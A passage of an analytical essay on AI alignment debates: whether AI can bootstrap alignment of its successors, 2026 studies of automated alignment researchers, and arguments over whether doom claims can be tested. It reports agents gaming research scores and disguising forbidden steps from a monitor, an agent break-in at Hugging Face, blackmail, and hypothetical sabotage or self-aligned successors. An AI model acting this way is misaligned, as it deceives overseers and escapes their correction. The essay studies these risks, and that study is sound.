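In September 2025, Clymer replied to the book by setting a lower standard for the base case. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about an AI that gains vast power and options it never had in training. Clymer agrees that it is hard to predict what such an AI would do, and notes that most humans couldn't be trusted with unlimited power either. But the first AI in the chain, he argues, would only have to follow instructions on research projects lasting about a year. To take over, it would have to disobey on a task much like the ones it was trained on, and Clymer doesn't see why an AI that had learned to follow instructions on those tasks would do that. He cites research in which models trained to follow instructions on a narrow set of tasks, such as answering questions in English, also followed them in programming and in other languages.

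One reader replied that Clymer was assuming something close to a solution to alignment, because a trustworthy agent of this kind would be one. The reader wrote that Claude still cheated on hour-long programming tasks, which at least come with automatic checks. Another objected that a year of valuable research requires general reasoning, and that an agent with that ability could also question why it was doing the research at all.

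Clymer accepted that the first agents to match human researchers might scheme. He thought the question could go either way and objected mainly to the book's confidence. His argument undermines the claim that the base case is hopeless, but it depends on the real tasks resembling the training tasks in the respects that matter to the AI. An AI that can tell which work people will check might treat similar projects differently.

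MIRI's *The Problem* suggests that AI will far surpass people soon after it can compete with them at all. In a discussion of the statement, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that AIs of roughly human ability might exist for several years before anything vastly more capable. Researchers could use them for alignment research, study them to learn when serious misalignment appears, and give them jobs they wouldn't trust a superintelligence to do. One of the statement's defenders agreed that the passage was exaggerated, but doubted that a few extra years would change the conclusion.

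Yudkowsky answered with a story about a city that raises a dragon. The citizens can learn a lot from the dragon while it is small, but at some point it becomes able to burn the city, and their methods then have to work the first time, whether the dragon took a day or a decade to grow up. He imagined 24 differences between AIs whose failures people survive and AIs whose failures they don't. Twelve give some early sign, careful developers anticipate another six, and the last six come as a surprise. He wrote that everyone dies if two thirds of the developers' solutions still work after the surprises and one third fail.

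The last part doesn't follow if the solutions back each other up. Suppose three safeguards each have an independent two-in-three chance of surviving. Developers who need all three have an 8/27 chance of success, or about 30%, while developers who need only one have a 26/27 chance, or about 96%. Real safeguards lie somewhere in between, and they might share a weakness that makes them fail together.

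Shlegeris replied that Yudkowsky had conflated AIs becoming willing to act against people with AIs becoming able to succeed. If they become willing long before they are able, researchers can study the problem while it is still survivable. If they become far better than people at research long before they are willing, they can help solve it. The worst case is that both happen at about the same time, and Shlegeris saw no strong argument for expecting that. This is the best reply to the threshold argument because it accepts that a useful AI would be *able* to do great harm. The reply is weaker if AIs become willing early, because a fix for clumsy scheming may not work on skilled scheming.

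Another participant in the same discussion roughly estimated a 60% chance of AIs not scheming in most situations until somewhat after they surpass top human experts at nearly everything. He put about 35% on both this happening and people then successfully handing over the alignment work. These figures imply that the handover has about a 58% chance (0.35/0.60) of succeeding if the first condition holds, so he was about as worried about the second stage as the first.

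### Do current models already meet the base case?

Some people think the base case already holds. A reader of Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) wrote that it works because of Opus 3, an Anthropic model from 2024. Another researcher, who generally expects alignment to be hard, argued that if the first AI able to improve itself is only slightly more capable than current models, it will probably be about as well aligned as they are, and they mostly seem to try to do what people ask. Experiments on current models would then count as work on the base case itself. He considered it plausible but probably false that the first such AI will be only slightly more capable.

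Hubinger also called current models quite well aligned, but that may be weak evidence about a slightly more capable model with much more freedom. One of Clymer's critics warned that people might mistake a system that isn't yet dangerous for one that is aligned. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects trouble particularly when AI goes from less powerful than humans to more powerful, because it can then do many more things, including deceive people. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him and reports that he puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

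The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 counts against the claim in its strong form. Agents that attack another company during a test are not following instructions reliably enough to run safety research unsupervised, though the break-in doesn't show that they had long-term goals of their own. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy and said it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A defender of bootstrapping could fairly say that people noticed the failure and responded, as the plan requires, but would still be conceding that these models were not yet good enough.

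### How small faults add up

Suppose the base case is true and each AI has a 98% chance of producing an aligned successor. One of Clymer's readers used this figure to argue that alignment becomes less likely to survive with each step in a long chain. If failures are independent and nobody repairs them, the chance that alignment survives *n* steps is 0.98ⁿ, which is about 67% for twenty steps. With a 95% chance at each step, it is about 36%. For a 90% chance over twenty steps, each step would need to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

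A shorter chain has fewer chances to fail. Five steps, each with a 98% chance of success, would all succeed about 90% of the time. But if the chain has to reach the same final capability, each step must involve a larger increase in capability and will probably be less reliable.

The calculation also changes if failures aren't independent. In the extreme case, a single alignment method has a 98% chance of working at every step and a 2% chance of working at none, so the whole chain succeeds 98% of the time. Shared causes of failure make a set of safety tests less informative, but here they raise the chance of success, because the chain needs every step to succeed. If later steps are harder, the chance of success at each step could also fall, and an estimate from the first few handovers would be too optimistic.

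Repair makes the biggest difference. Suppose 5% of handovers go wrong, but people or trusted AIs detect and fix nine out of ten of these before the faulty AI builds its own successor. Then only 0.5% of handovers leave a lasting fault, and a chain of twenty succeeds about 90% of the time, compared with 36% without repair. This works only if the checkers don't share the fault and the repair removes it rather than hiding its signs.

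Clymer expects the chain to do some of this repair itself. He describes a "basin" in which AIs that follow instructions in some situations build AIs that follow them in more. Whether such a basin exists depends on how much of each fault passes to the next generation. As an illustration, let every generation add one unit of new error to what it inherits:

- If it also removes half of the inherited error, the total never rises above 2 units.
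- If it passes on everything, the total after twenty generations is 20.
- If it makes inherited errors 10% worse, the total is about 57.

Nobody has measured which of these is closest to the truth. The answer probably depends on the kind of fault. An AI that wants to help but misunderstands something has a reason to look for its mistake, while one with a goal it wants to protect has a reason to pass that goal on.

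Hubinger worries mainly about the second kind. He thinks a single new model is unlikely to be able to take over the world by itself. But people will very likely use it to help design its successor, and a misaligned model could align that successor to itself instead of to them, leaving any takeover to a more capable descendant. Even if every later model then aligned its successor perfectly, it would be passing on the wrong goal.

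He also suspects that such sabotage could be simple. A model might reverse the sign of an experimental result, which takes so little planning that its written reasoning could show nothing suspicious. Others in the discussion replied that having to keep its plans out of its written reasoning would still greatly limit what a saboteur could do. If developers cross-checked research and planted realistic traps, they argued, a model would have to reason at length to avoid being caught.

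### Is a slightly smarter successor easier to supervise?

The main argument for the induction step is that no AI in the chain has to align anything vastly smarter than itself. Clymer uses the example of superintelligences building enormous structures around a star. People could not oversee that work, so slightly weaker superintelligences would oversee it instead. As the work AIs did became harder to check, AIs would also do more of the checking.

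He suggests two ways an AI trusted with year-long projects could train a successor for two-year projects. Many copies of the first AI could work together to grade the successor. Or the first AI could collect difficult forecasting questions about past events and hide the answers from the successor. The first AI could then score predictions that it couldn't have made itself. The second method uses ground truth, so it works only for abilities that such questions can measure.

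Another defender adds that a new model is weaker than its predecessor for most of its training. The predecessor could instil good values early, while it is still more capable, and then try to preserve them. He also cites the first sandwiching experiment as evidence that the induction step works. This is weak support, because the people in that experiment had knowledge the model lacked. An overseer worse than its successor at everything would have no such advantage, although it could use more computing power on each decision.

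Hubinger agreed that this step-by-step approach is the main hope and has a reasonable chance of working. But he had doubts about the size of the steps. He thinks AI progress is smooth but exponential, so the difference between one model and the next keeps growing. He also reported that Anthropic still relied extensively on direct human review to catch alignment problems.

Whether the capability gap between successive models is growing depends on how capability is measured. The length of tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially, so its logarithm has grown linearly. A critic who had worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, said that it had also grown roughly linearly. On such a scale, each model beats the last by about the same margin. Hubinger replied that AI companies' revenue is growing exponentially, which suggests that the range of work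 AI can do is too. None of these metrics directly measures how well one model can supervise the next. In the oversight games that Engels and colleagues studied, oversight was less likely to succeed when the overseen system was stronger, even when the gap in Elo scores stayed the same. If that holds for real oversight, supervising each new model could become harder even if the capability gap doesn't grow.

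Another objection is that new capabilities bring new *kinds* of alignment problem. One of Clymer's readers pointed out that an overseer that no longer makes up facts is better than one that does, but fixing this hardly helps it deal with a successor that flatters its users. The reader compared bootstrapping to computer security, where engineers keep fixing holes while new features create more. Splitting a large change into small steps helps only if what an AI learns from one step applies to the next.

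The researcher who considered the case for current models thought the chain would eventually reach an AI that could build its successor but not align it. Progress in capability is easier to verify than progress in alignment. Anyone who doubts that a system is superintelligent can ask it to make a trillion dollars, but no comparable request would show that it is aligned. He hoped researchers could find stricter standards that imply alignment and are easier to check, though meeting them might take much more work.

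### Which premise would have to go?

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that human-level AI will exist for years and still reject bootstrapping. To accept bootstrapping, they would have to give up the premise that an AI able to do the decisive research can't be trusted before people have solved alignment. A research agent that stayed honest when it had a real opportunity to sabotage its successor would be evidence against that premise. They could still argue that a later generation would fail to align its successor.

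Clymer would have to give up the base case if agents that behaved well on supervised research began to cheat on similar work they believed nobody would check. Hubinger's worry would remain even if they didn't cheat, because he accepts that current models are fairly well aligned. Refuting his idea that the steps keep getting harder would require evidence that each model can supervise the next as well as its predecessor supervised it. Lermen's objection doesn't require either premise to be false, because companies that could build a sound chain might still lose the chance if they or their competitors moved on to the next model too soon.

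Bootstrapping depends on both premises, so a critic need only undermine one to show that the plan is unsafe. Showing that it will almost certainly fail requires a much stronger argument. A critic who gives each premise an independent 50% chance of being true should still give the plan a 25% chance of working.

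## What happened when AI agents were set to do alignment research?

Much of the argument over bootstrapping concerns AIs that nobody has built yet, but in 2026 researchers began to measure how much alignment research existing models could do. Anthropic published two studies of *automated alignment researchers* (AARs), AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments. Both used *outcome-gradable* tasks, in which a score on held-out data (data not used in training) measures how well a method worked.

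### Nine agents and a weak supervisor

In the April study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the weak-to-strong problem that Burns and colleagues had studied in 2023. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The student had to judge which of two chat replies was better, a task much like the reward-modelling one on which Burns and colleagues had got poor results.

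Each agent worked in its own isolated computing environment, with training tools and code for existing methods. The agents shared findings on a forum and could copy each other's code. They could not see the correct answers. To test a method, an agent sent the student's predictions to a server, which returned the PGR.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, so their student did almost as well as one trained on correct labels. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112 hours, so the agents had roughly seven times the working time.

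Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or weighting some training examples more heavily. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Agents did worse when given detailed instructions. Those that had to follow a fixed workflow rushed untested ideas into full experiments, while those that planned their own work first ran a small test of whether an idea's main assumption held.

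One method the agents found reached a PGR of 0.68. The student first trains only on the half of the examples that the weak supervisor labelled most confidently, then on the full set with smaller adjustments. Suppose the supervisor is right about 90% of the examples in the confident half and 60% of the rest. The student then starts with labels that are 10% wrong instead of 25%. By the time it trains on the less accurate labels, it has learned much of the task, and each example changes it less. This works only if the supervisor's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

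Another method, which reached 0.75, keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student model's measure of text similarity. Wen and colleagues call this idea "alien". They could still understand the agents' ideas, and checking them took far less time than coming up with them would have. This gives some support to Leike's view that evaluating research is easier than producing it, but each of these ideas came with a score.

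### Did the methods work elsewhere?

A method that scores 0.97 on one dataset may succeed because of peculiarities of that dataset. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on new tasks, checking answers to mathematics problems and checking code, and changed only the settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's judgments from before training, which were much weaker for code.

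The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and corrects the doubtful ones using the strong model's preferences. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Sonnet's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels much. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited those preferences poorly, because they only tried having the model pick A or B without reasoning first.

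Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also reports that the best method failed in production. But according to the research post, the method tried in production had scored 0.78 on the chat data, below the best method's 0.97. The trial therefore shows that a good result on small models may not carry over to a large one, but it doesn't show how the best method would have done.

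A more basic limitation is that the search depended on correct answers. The agents could check a score based on those answers as often as they liked, and they used it to decide which ideas to keep. Developers could apply a method found this way to a superhuman model, but they couldn't repeat the search on it.

### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner turned to faults that developers already measure with public tests (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). For each of ten faults, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to train it out of a small open model. Four other agents first surveyed the literature. Each attempt could use about half an hour of training on one graphics processor, and the agents could not train the small model to imitate a more capable one.

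Before each attempt, the agent wrote a short paper describing its method. It could not change this paper after seeing the result, which stopped it from inventing a justification afterwards. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code and rejected methods that broke the rules.

The score for each test was

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

This resembles the PGR, except that a value of 1 means perfect behaviour on the test. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. If it closes none of the gap on one test, the score is zero. An agent therefore couldn't score well by improving only on the easy tests.

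| Fault | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Pursues a proxy instead of what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says things it knows are false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with harmful requests that someone has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
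| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Chen and colleagues kept one further test for each fault hidden from the agents, and the top method improved the model's score on that test for all ten faults. The improvement persisted when the researchers applied a leading method for each fault to a model between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, though these models were still small, with at most 14 billion parameters. The methods also reduced the faults in almost every comparison using Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through difficult simulated conversations.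 Petri was the cleanest check because nobody had used it to choose the methods.

The results depended on having several tests per fault. When agents worked on only one test, their gains did not carry over to others. People therefore still had to find or build enough different tests of the same fault and make sure they were sound.

Chen and colleagues discarded any method that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. A loss counted only if it was too large to put down to chance, so a small real loss could pass. In the revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, they write that the methods "largely" preserve capability, and they have dropped "reliably" from the title. They also removed the claim that an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, decides whether a fix works. That change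 seems more accurate to me, because people selected the benchmarks and language models grade some of them.

### The comparison with people

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had each worked on technical AI safety for at least a year. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On jailbreaks, for example, the best human idea closed about 10% of the gap, compared with the agents' 67%.

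Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not see how their ideas scored and improve them. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and chance varied their scores with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high on average. That is far too little to explain the difference on jailbreaks, but the people's inability to revise their ideas could explain much more.

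Across 30 runs of each kind, agents that started from one of the human ideas did about as well as agents that didn't. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But all of these agents had surveyed the published literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which is a known technique. In a single trial without the literature survey, the share of the gap closed on sycophancy fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. The agents were evidently good at refining existing methods, but this is weak evidence about how they would do on problems for which nobody has published a promising method.

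### A weaker model trains a stronger one

Another trial in the August study came closer to bootstrapping. Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Opus is slightly more capable, scoring 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index to Sonnet's 156. Sonnet could create training data but not change how the training worked.

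In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions. The best used around 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. A weaker model thus found a way to make a stronger one behave much better on a broad audit, which is early evidence for one part of the induction step.

This time, however, Sonnet was working to raise the score on the audit, Petri, so Petri no longer served as an independent check. Chen and colleagues rejected solutions that made Opus more aware of being tested or more likely to refuse harmless requests. They did not test whether the improvement would survive the extensive further reinforcement learning on other tasks that a production model would normally go through. The result also doesn't address Hubinger's worry about a model that aligns its successor to itself. A successor with a hidden goal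 might get a good Petri score, and nobody had reason to think that Sonnet was trying to give Opus such a goal.

### How the agents cheated

In the April study, the agents often raised their scores without making progress on weak supervision. Some exploited accidental patterns in the data, some kept the results of lucky runs, and some extracted information about the correct answers from the scoring system. None of the authors had predicted these tricks, and when they changed the set-up to prevent cheating, the agents found new tricks. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten for hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected cheating.

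Chen and colleagues had an AI monitor read the full record of every attempt in the main experiments, including the agent's reasoning. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it built training data to imitate a test, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden step from the reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one of these. Only one of the cheating attempts, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its fault, and none of the methods in the published results came from cheating.

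The 2.4% includes only the cheating the monitor caught. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed each case and also powered the agents, so the checker and the agents might share blind spots about what counts as cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. Chen and colleagues add that these agents weren't trying very hard to escape detection.

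### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents problems that have no such score. The team, led from Princeton University, took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, but not published, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. One question, on a subject close to alignment, was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables have changed from what it can handle reliably. An author of each original paper graded the agent's attempt as a conference reviewer would.

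The main trials used Claude Opus 4.8, which had done very well in the August study. Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 for its own running costs, plus computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults in their computing set-up and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for more readable papers.

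Both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The graders thought the agents had started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to their own early ideas. But the agents abandoned these after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent working on tables ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the inference "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

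Each agent could also send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the criticisms that the human graders made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a different approach. One of the outside reviewing tools was more lenient, and the agents gave its reviews too much weight.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same problems. They found no significant reward hacking in the main trials, and the agents were quick to give up attractive claims that their evidence didn't support. Helper agents invented or misreported results in five cases, but the main agent caught all of them.

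Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Several members of the core team were known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near, which they disclose as a possible bias. David Africa graded the personas paper. In March, he had argued in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) that AI could not yet replace human judgment about which research questions matter, and that this was unlikely to change within 18 months. His verdict on the agent's paper fits that prediction, but he gave the higher of the two scores.

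Before the trials, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators what they expected. Their median estimate of the chance of a paper worth at least a weak acceptance was 30%. Nearly all of those who answered the question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

### What each side can take from the trials

People who favour automating alignment research can fairly say that part of it is already automated. Given a good measure of success, agents find better methods than a few people did in a limited time. In the August study, an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main job left for people is to design evaluations. Anthropic suggests that agents might make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are likely to work, by trying a very large number of ideas.

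That substitution needs an easy way to tell good attempts from bad ones. If attempts can be scored, developers can run 150 and keep the best, but otherwise somebody has to read 150 papers like those that Africa and Nguyen rejected. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision for the April study because it thinks better methods of weak supervision could help train agents for work that is harder to score, such as planning a research project. So far this is only a hope, since the one method the researchers tried on a production model brought no measurable gain.

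Critics can point to how Anthropic chose its tasks. Anthropic writes that the April problem was "unusually well-suited to automation" and that most alignment problems are not so neat. Chen and colleagues say they picked measurable faults partly because these are safer to automate, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues on the danger of handing over work that people can't reliably judge. Bowkis and colleagues had used the April study as an example of an early stage of automation, in which people still make most of the judgments that matter. The two groups agree on this point, so a good result on scored tasks doesn't count against the warning about work that people can't reliably judge.

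MIRI's researchers do not appear to have published a response to either Anthropic study. The results fit easily with their distinction between weak and strong superalignment, because finding better training methods for known faults is the limited kind of help they already expected from AI. Chen and colleagues themselves give some support to Lermen's prediction that capability research would speed up first. They expect that serious alignment failures may appear only when agents work for several days, which would slow experiments, and that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability.

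The contrast between the August study and the work of Kirgis and colleagues is striking because both used Opus 4.8, but they differed in more than the absence of a score. Kirgis and colleagues asked for an original paper good enough for a leading conference, while Chen and colleagues asked for an improvement on existing tests. The agents in the August study also worked in teams and received feedback after each short experiment.

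The rejected papers also bear on the dispute about checking research. The graders easily saw that the work was poor, and the AI reviewer noticed much of what was wrong, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to supervise such agents. But both papers were bad, so the trial can't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognized a good one. It also didn't test the case that most worries Bowkis and colleagues, a wrong paper that convinces its reviewers. Africa and Nguyen could draw on months of work on the same questions, an advantage reviewers won't have when a company gives its agents new questions.

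## Can the critics' claim be tested, and what do they propose instead?

The 2026 trials did little to settle the dispute, because the agents' successes and failures both fit the critics' view. Experimenters may reasonably ask what result the critics would count as evidence against that view. If critics can dismiss every success as an easy case, only evidence from a superintelligence could refute the critique.

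A claim is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. "The sky may or may not be green" is not falsifiable, because it is consistent with any observation. Some researchers complain that the case for catastrophe is similarly consistent with anything present models do.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and report that their critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world. They want a theory of superintelligence that also makes testable predictions about earlier systems, and they call a theory without any such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that demanding evidence from an existing superintelligence would be unreasonable.

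Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a model's friendliness reveals little about its motives, because training rewarded it for sounding friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning would make any kindness suspicious. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody believes this without specific evidence. One weakness of the comparison is that people know from long experience that colleagues very rarely poison one another, but they have no such experience with AI systems that could profit from deceiving them and get away with it.

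The book's online appendix does list some evidence: Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, and xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares would expect such behaviour from AIs with alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that all these behaviours are rare and humanlike. S.K., a LessWrong user who answered their essay point by point, offers GPT-4o's obsession with spirals as a less human example. S.K. also thinks human drives in an AI would be little comfort, since humans have committed genocide.

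The list creates a difficulty for the critics too. If bad behaviour supports their theory, good behaviour must count against it at least a little. Suppose their theory gives each new model a 20% chance of a serious failure, and a rival theory gives it 5%. Someone who starts 90% confident in the critics' theory should become about 97% confident after one failure, or 88% confident after one model without a failure. Ten models in a row without a failure would lower their confidence from 90% to about 62%, if each counted as separate evidence. Critics can avoid this drop by saying that good behaviour is equally likely on both theories, but then they can't use the failures as evidence either.

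### Did the critics revise their theory afterwards?

Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining everything after the fact. They say the two did not foresee language models or how easy it would be to make AI this capable friendly, but later claimed that their theory had always allowed for both.

An earlier argument between Barnett and Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, is a test case. Barnett had argued that MIRI once expected it to be very hard to write down a function that judges outcomes as people would, and that GPT-4 could now do roughly this when asked. Bensinger went back to the old texts and pointed to a paper on value learning, where Soares had already said that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions wouldn't necessarily act on them. MIRI had worried about getting human values into an AI's goals, whereas GPT-4 had only shown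 that an AI could learn what those values are.

Bensinger also quotes a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2016, before chatbots like today's existed. He describes programmers who build an AI to produce smiles. At first, it can do this only by making people happy. After an upgrade, it thinks of giving them heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for that. Later it understands the programmers well enough to know they would stop its next idea, so it keeps its behaviour reassuring, and they are delighted by how many moral problems it gets right.

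This answers the accusation that MIRI invented the explanation later. It doesn't make the theory easier to test, because the AI in the story behaves well when it is too weak to misbehave and again when it is clever enough to pretend to be aligned. An observer who saw only good behaviour couldn't tell either stage from real alignment.

The critics also don't get much credit for predicting that AIs would exploit their reward signals, though some of their supporters claim it for them. A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay pointed to a 1998 paper, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. The paper rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles near its starting point. Researchers therefore knew about the problem before MIRI existed.

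### Christiano on vagueness

Christiano had made a more constructive version of the complaint in his 2022 reply to Soares's survey, where he called the left turn too vague to guide research. He thought Soares had had little chance to check his sense of the "hard part" against reality or formal reasoning. Christiano had spent a lot of time around MIRI and suspected he understood its position better than almost anyone outside it, but he couldn't tell what Soares's argument was, because the thinking had happened in private and only the resulting intuitions were public.

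He used "concrete" to mean that someone can give examples of the difficulty, say at which step of a plan it will appear, and change their mind if it doesn't appear there. He was not asking for mathematics. Researchers can falsify a claim that meets this standard without a superintelligence, because they can check a proposed failure on paper.

Wentworth objected that experts often have good reasons they can't yet formalize. He compared Christiano to someone who claims to have no idea whether an updated Covid vaccine works until a large clinical trial is complete. After Christiano explained that he wanted examples rather than formal proofs, Wentworth wrote that he basically accepted the reply.

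Another reader noticed that Christiano thought Soares and Yudkowsky were vague about problems, while they thought other researchers were vague about solutions. Christiano disputed the charge of vagueness about solutions, because his group was writing down specific algorithms and then searching for cases where they would do the wrong thing.

Some researchers whose plans Soares criticized were more sympathetic. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had worked on making AI truthful, agreed that more people should aim at the central problem. But he couldn't yet see it clearly, and he feared that attacking it too early would produce work that missed the point. He preferred to work on related questions and return to the central problem from time to time.

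### Can an untested claim be sound?

The critics answer that some claims about future systems have to rest on reasoning. One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay gave the example of deception during training. If a person can work out how a model might fake good behaviour to protect its goals, a much more capable model might work it out too, even if no present model can. Sceptics, like the critics, can explain away results they don't like. The same reader complained that they dismiss such behaviour as artificial when researchers produce it in an experiment.

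S.K. adds that no existing model could take over the world or survive without people, so it would gain nothing by trying. The absence of attempts is therefore weak evidence about models that could succeed. Once a model could succeed, a failed test might leave no chance to run another. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line between harmless and unstoppable systems. Microsoft is hard to shut down, but it can't conquer the world, and they expect AIs to go through a similar intermediate stage in which people can watch for problems and correct them. They note that language models became far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without any theoretical breakthrough, because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

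The break-in at Hugging Face roughly matches their description, since it did no irreparable harm and OpenAI responded. But the critics also expect a period in which failures are survivable. They doubt that repairs made in that period will still work on a system nobody can stop, and the break-in does not test that doubt.

A MIRI employee has defended confidence about the outcome by comparing it to chess. People know that Stockfish, a very strong chess program, will beat a human even though they can't say which moves it will make. On this view, it doesn't matter much that Yudkowsky misjudged which kind of AI would succeed. The comparison does show that a result can be predicted more reliably than the steps leading to it. But people trust Stockfish because they have seen chess programs win many games. The comparison also assumes that the AI will be humanity's opponent, which is the point in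 dispute.

A claim that nobody can test for now may still be true. But as one participant in these debates put it, high confidence in a practically untestable claim should arouse suspicion. Richard Ngo, another researcher whose views Soares had criticized, gave Soares's picture a probability of perhaps 20% and thought several other pictures plausible. Someone can take the argument seriously at that level without evidence from a superintelligence. MIRI's leadership gives a figure of more than 90%, which needs much stronger support than an argument that hasn't been shown to fail.

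### What would impress them

In answer to a question from Bensinger, Soares named two results that would impress him. One was understanding models well enough to predict precisely the capabilities and quirks of the next generation before running it. The other was a simple theory of how a mind can be aimed at a goal, though he mostly didn't expect there to be time to find one.

| Asked for by | Result | Position in late 2026 |
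|---|---|---|
| Soares | A precise forecast of the next model's abilities and quirks | Developers can forecast some overall scores, but not this |
| Soares | A simple theory of how to aim a mind at a goal | No accepted theory |
| Christiano | Otherwise promising plans that all fail because of a left turn | None when he asked in 2022, and no agreed example since |
| Barnett and colleagues | A testable prediction about present systems that follows from the critics' theory | Disputed |

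OpenAI's forecasts of some aspects of GPT-4's performance were a step towards the first result, but OpenAI made them by extrapolating measurements, not by knowing how the model works. The 2026 trials suggest that the result is still far off, since researchers did not foresee how the agents would cheat or how good they would be at engineering.

Soares compares the understanding he wants to reading a computer program. Someone who sees only the binary code might learn how the machine uses its memory without knowing what the program is for. He accepts that interpretability researchers have made real progress. Neel Nanda, for example, worked out how a small network does modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. If nobody had known that method, people could have learned it from the network. Soares says nobody has been able to do the equivalent for large models, which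 would mean studying how a model does something and then writing a better algorithm by hand. Yudkowsky had similar priorities in 2021, when he wanted researchers to look inside GPT-3.

These results would show progress on the hard part of alignment, but they would not test whether a sharp left turn will happen, because how well people understand models does not settle that question. Testing the prediction would require the capability threshold that Soares left unspecified.

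### Natural abstractions

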